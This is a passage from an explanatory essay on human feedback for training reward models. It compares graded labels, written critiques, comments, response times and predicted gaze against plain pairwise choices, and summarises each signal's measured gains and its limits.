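| Better, same or worse | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties produced most of the gain from five levels. On new pairs from the training dataset, finer labels helped by less than a point. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced some clear preferences with ties while keeping the number of training pairs fixed. This did not consistently improve accuracy on RewardBench.

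These simulated labels were designed to be right on average. A human rater who clicks "slightly better" may mean that she is unsure, or that she is sure but the difference is trivial. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that it means 75% of the population would agree. That would make the labels easier to interpret, but it asks the rater to predict other people's opinions when the developer may have wanted her own judgement of the advice.

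### Rewarding a model for giving the rater's reasons

Many newer reward models are language models that write a critique of both responses before choosing one. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for choosing the response the human rater chose. With only two options, such a model can easily make the right choice for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The human rater picked the better answer because the other contained historical errors. The model picked the same answer for its structure and called both factually correct.

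Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which raters explain their choices in writing, to measure how often this happens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 34%. A critique counted as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one, so a sound critique could count as flawed if it gave reasons the rater hadn't mentioned.

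They then changed the training reward. The model still gets 0 for choosing the wrong response and 1 for choosing the right one. It also gets a bonus if it chooses correctly and its main points sufficiently match the rater's. GPT-5-mini compares the points. This trains the model's reasoning to match the rater's comments, whereas ordinary training would use only her choice of response.

With the bonus, a 7-billion-parameter reward model improved on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report that its average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores they list for the improved model average 63.4%, which makes the gain 1.9 points instead of 3.2.

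The researchers also trained two chatbots, one with each version of the reward model. Four language models judged the answers, preferring those from the chatbot trained with the critique-based version 52.3% of the time and the other chatbot's 39.4% of the time. The rest were ties. The preferred answers were shorter on average, so the judges weren't simply rewarding length. But no human compared the two chatbots, so the result shows only how language models rate them.

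Written reasons are expensive to collect, and most of the 164,000 pairs in the training set had none. Giving the bonus only where comments existed worked worse than never using comments. Wang and colleagues solved this by training another model to predict the bonus for the remaining pairs and updating it as the reward model changed. This made each training step about 26% slower for the smaller reward model and 17% slower for one with 32 billion parameters.

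### Human reasons or just more supervision?

A comment gives the model more to learn from than a click does, so a gain from comments could come from the amount of supervision rather than from the human judgement in it. To test this, a developer could train one reward model on human critiques and another on the same number of critiques written by a language model that knows which response won. Wang and colleagues mainly compare human critiques with no critiques.

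One test suggests that the human reasons mattered. The researchers marked 49 model-written critiques as right or wrong and had language models do the same. Without the rater's comment, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the researchers on 36 of the 49 and GPT-5-mini on 24. When the models compared the main points of each critique with those in the rater's comment, agreement rose to 45 and 42. The comments apparently contained something the models missed on their own, although the sample is small and the researchers' own marks were treated as correct.

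An experiment outside language-model training suggests the opposite. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) had 26 people teach a simulated agent to follow a path across a grid scattered with furniture. Only the participants could see the path. After each of the agent's four attempts, some participants chose between two routes, while others wrote comments, which GPT-4o translated into labels for particular squares. The researchers also simulated agents that received perfectly accurate scores.

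| Feedback | Agents that followed the path exactly after four rounds |
|---|---|
| A choice between two routes | 0% |
| A comment, used only for how positive it sounded | 0% |
| A comment, translated into labels for squares | 0% |
| The same, after advice on what to write | 25.5% |
| An accurate score for the whole route | 0% |
| An accurate mark for every square | 25.0% |

Marks for each square worked as well as the best comments, even though they contain no reasons. Agents never produced a perfect path from an accurate score for the whole route, or from comments that they used only as praise or blame. Good comments helped mainly by locating the mistakes, but a person could also use them to suggest squares that the agent had never visited. After one round, agents with guided comments made fewer errors than those with accurate marks, but by the fourth round the agents with marks made fewer.

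When people were given no advice, their comments often relied on things only they could see. One participant told the agent to "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the agent didn't know where either was. Such comments still reduced the average number of errors about as much as comparisons did. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues solved much of the problem with a short list of instructions. But the participants knew exactly what they wanted and could point to it, so the experiment can't show how well comments convey a judgement that a person struggles to explain.

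The same idea applied to text would let a rater mark the sentence in the longer answer saying that the dizziness usually passes. The reward model's training data would then identify the sentence she objected to, which the model would otherwise have to infer from many comparisons. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, reports that labelling the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning helps it generalise better. The survey cites *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu et al., 2023) for the complaint that pairwise labels carry little information.

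The survey also includes an analysis of HelpSteer3, and one of its results seems to favour plain comparisons. One rater's choice already contained most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and her score and written comment added only a little. This is unsurprising, because the majority's choice is itself built from such individual choices. For predicting how strongly a rater preferred a response, her comment added about 0.89 bits to what her choice revealed. Some of that may come from comments that restate the score, as when a rater writes that one response is much better. Still, the result suggests that comments are most useful for information that a choice doesn't record, such as strength of preference.

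### How long a choice takes

Developers can also learn about strength of preference without asking for it. Psychologists often model a choice as a build-up of evidence that ends when it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Let v be the average rate at which evidence builds up in favour of the better response, and a the threshold. With random noise of a standard size,

chance of choosing the better response = σ(2av)

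average decision time = (a / v) · tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a is 1. At a rate of 3, a rater picks the better response 99.75% of the time, and at a rate of 6 she practically always does. A developer could hardly distinguish these cases by counting clicks, but the rater takes only half as long in the second.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes earlier work in which a simple model of this kind learned preferences from far less data than choices alone would require. The paper adds a training method in which small errors in estimating response times don't bias the learned rewards. The method clearly outperformed training on choices alone, but the test used preferences between images, which a person can take in at a glance.

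*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that response times make it possible to recover the average preference of a group of raters who want different things, even if nobody knows which rater made which choice. Gölz and colleagues' lower limit on distortion doesn't rule this out, because it applies to methods that use only the choices. In the earlier example of the plain-English reply, where the clicks for and against cancelled out, response times would break the tie if the reply's supporters chose much faster than the rest.

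According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, however, the standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times. Developers would have to collect new comparisons. They would also need to separate a rater's decision time from her reading time, which depends on the length of the answers and may be most of the total.

Even a perfect measure of decision time would share a weakness with counting clicks, because a rater's speed reflects how easy a difference is to see rather than how much it matters. She may reject a text with a spelling mistake in a second but hesitate for a minute over a dose that looks slightly too high.

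### Where a reader would look

Eye movements are a bodily signal, so they might seem better suited to capturing what language leaves out. *Seeing Eye to AI* (López-Cardona and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, which gives a reward model extra information about each word, such as how long readers look at it and how many times they return to it.

Eye-tracking is expensive, and most preference datasets don't include it, so GazeReward uses another model to predict from the text how people would read it. Because these predictions are calculated from the text alone, they can't add information about a rater's choice that isn't already in the text. They can still make the choice easier to learn, because the predictor was fitted to other people's recorded eye movements. But they don't show how the particular rater read the answer, such as whether she skimmed it or stopped at a word that worried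 her.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, refined the method by spreading each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours. They did this because people take in some of the text around the word they are looking at, about 3 or 4 letters to the left and 14 or 15 to the right. How far the time was spread in each direction was learned during training. The researchers tested this on about 7,850 examples from a public dataset, with six runs for each setting.

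When the gaze information followed the text as a separate input, accuracy in predicting raters' choices rose from 68.4% to 74.7% with one version of Llama 3 and from 69.2% to 74.8% with another. Adding it to the representation of each word instead raised accuracy by only 1.6 and 1.9 points. These gains are over the original GazeReward, so they don't show how much better the method is than training on plain text. The larger gains may also partly reflect more reliable training, because the original method's accuracy varied widely from run to run when gaze was a separate input.

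The learned spread usually extended further right than left, as it does in human readers. Lee and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model captures something about human attention. But the widths varied a lot between runs, and the predicted reading times could help a reward model for reasons unrelated to how people judge.

A more direct approach is to use real recordings. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kiegeland and colleagues that used human eye-tracking data as feedback in DPO. Recordings could show that a rater never looked at the sentence about the dose, in which case her click is little evidence about it. That would help a developer decide which comparisons to trust. But the man's body is what matters, and recordings of the rater's eyes, pulse or brain would only show how she responds to reading about dizziness.

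### What a fuller report can carry

The table compares each signal with the four steps of reduction. The third step is recording a choice, and the fourth is fitting a single score.

| Signal | Step it repairs | Measured gain | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated payments (Whitfill and Slocum) | Third | Found the rater's preferred model in 90.3% of trials, against 83.3%, but got no more held-out pairs right | Raters pay nothing and may misjudge how bad an outcome is |
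| Graded labels (Liu and colleagues) | Third | 3.5 to 4.3 points on RewardBench with five levels, using simulated labels | How much hangs on the choice |
| Written critiques (Wang and colleagues) | Third | 1.9 points on average over seven benchmarks | Reasons the rater can't put into words |
| Comments on particular squares (Martín-Urcelay and colleagues) | Third | 25.5% perfect paths, against none, when people had advice on what to write | Anything the person can't point to |
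| Response time | Third, and part of the fourth | Better than choices alone on images | Importance, where it differs from how easy a choice is |
| Predicted gaze (Lee and colleagues) | None | 1.6 to 6.4 points over an earlier gaze method | Everything about the individual rater |

None of these signals repairs the first two steps. In *The Philosophical Impossibility of Value Alignment*, Echo Liu argues that the usual engineering remedies "operate within RLHF's operational logic". The same objection applies to richer reports, since a price or a critique is also a record of what someone thought about a text.

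The reply is right about where these methods work, but that doesn't mean they fail. Payments improved the choice between models when wins and losses conflicted, and critiques made reward models more accurate, so the third step had been discarding information that training can use. Hindsight feedback also stays within RLHF, but it goes further by showing the judge an outcome, which repairs part of the second step. If every signal a developer could record counts as part of the same logic, no result could count against Liu. The reply also has no bearing on how good the advice to the man will be.

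A richer signal can reflect some of a rater's history. A rater who has had a bad fall and one who has not may click on the same answer but name different prices for it, without either having to describe a fall. A developer could test this by having both kinds of rater price the same answers and training a separate model on each group's prices. None of the experiments described here grouped raters by past experience.
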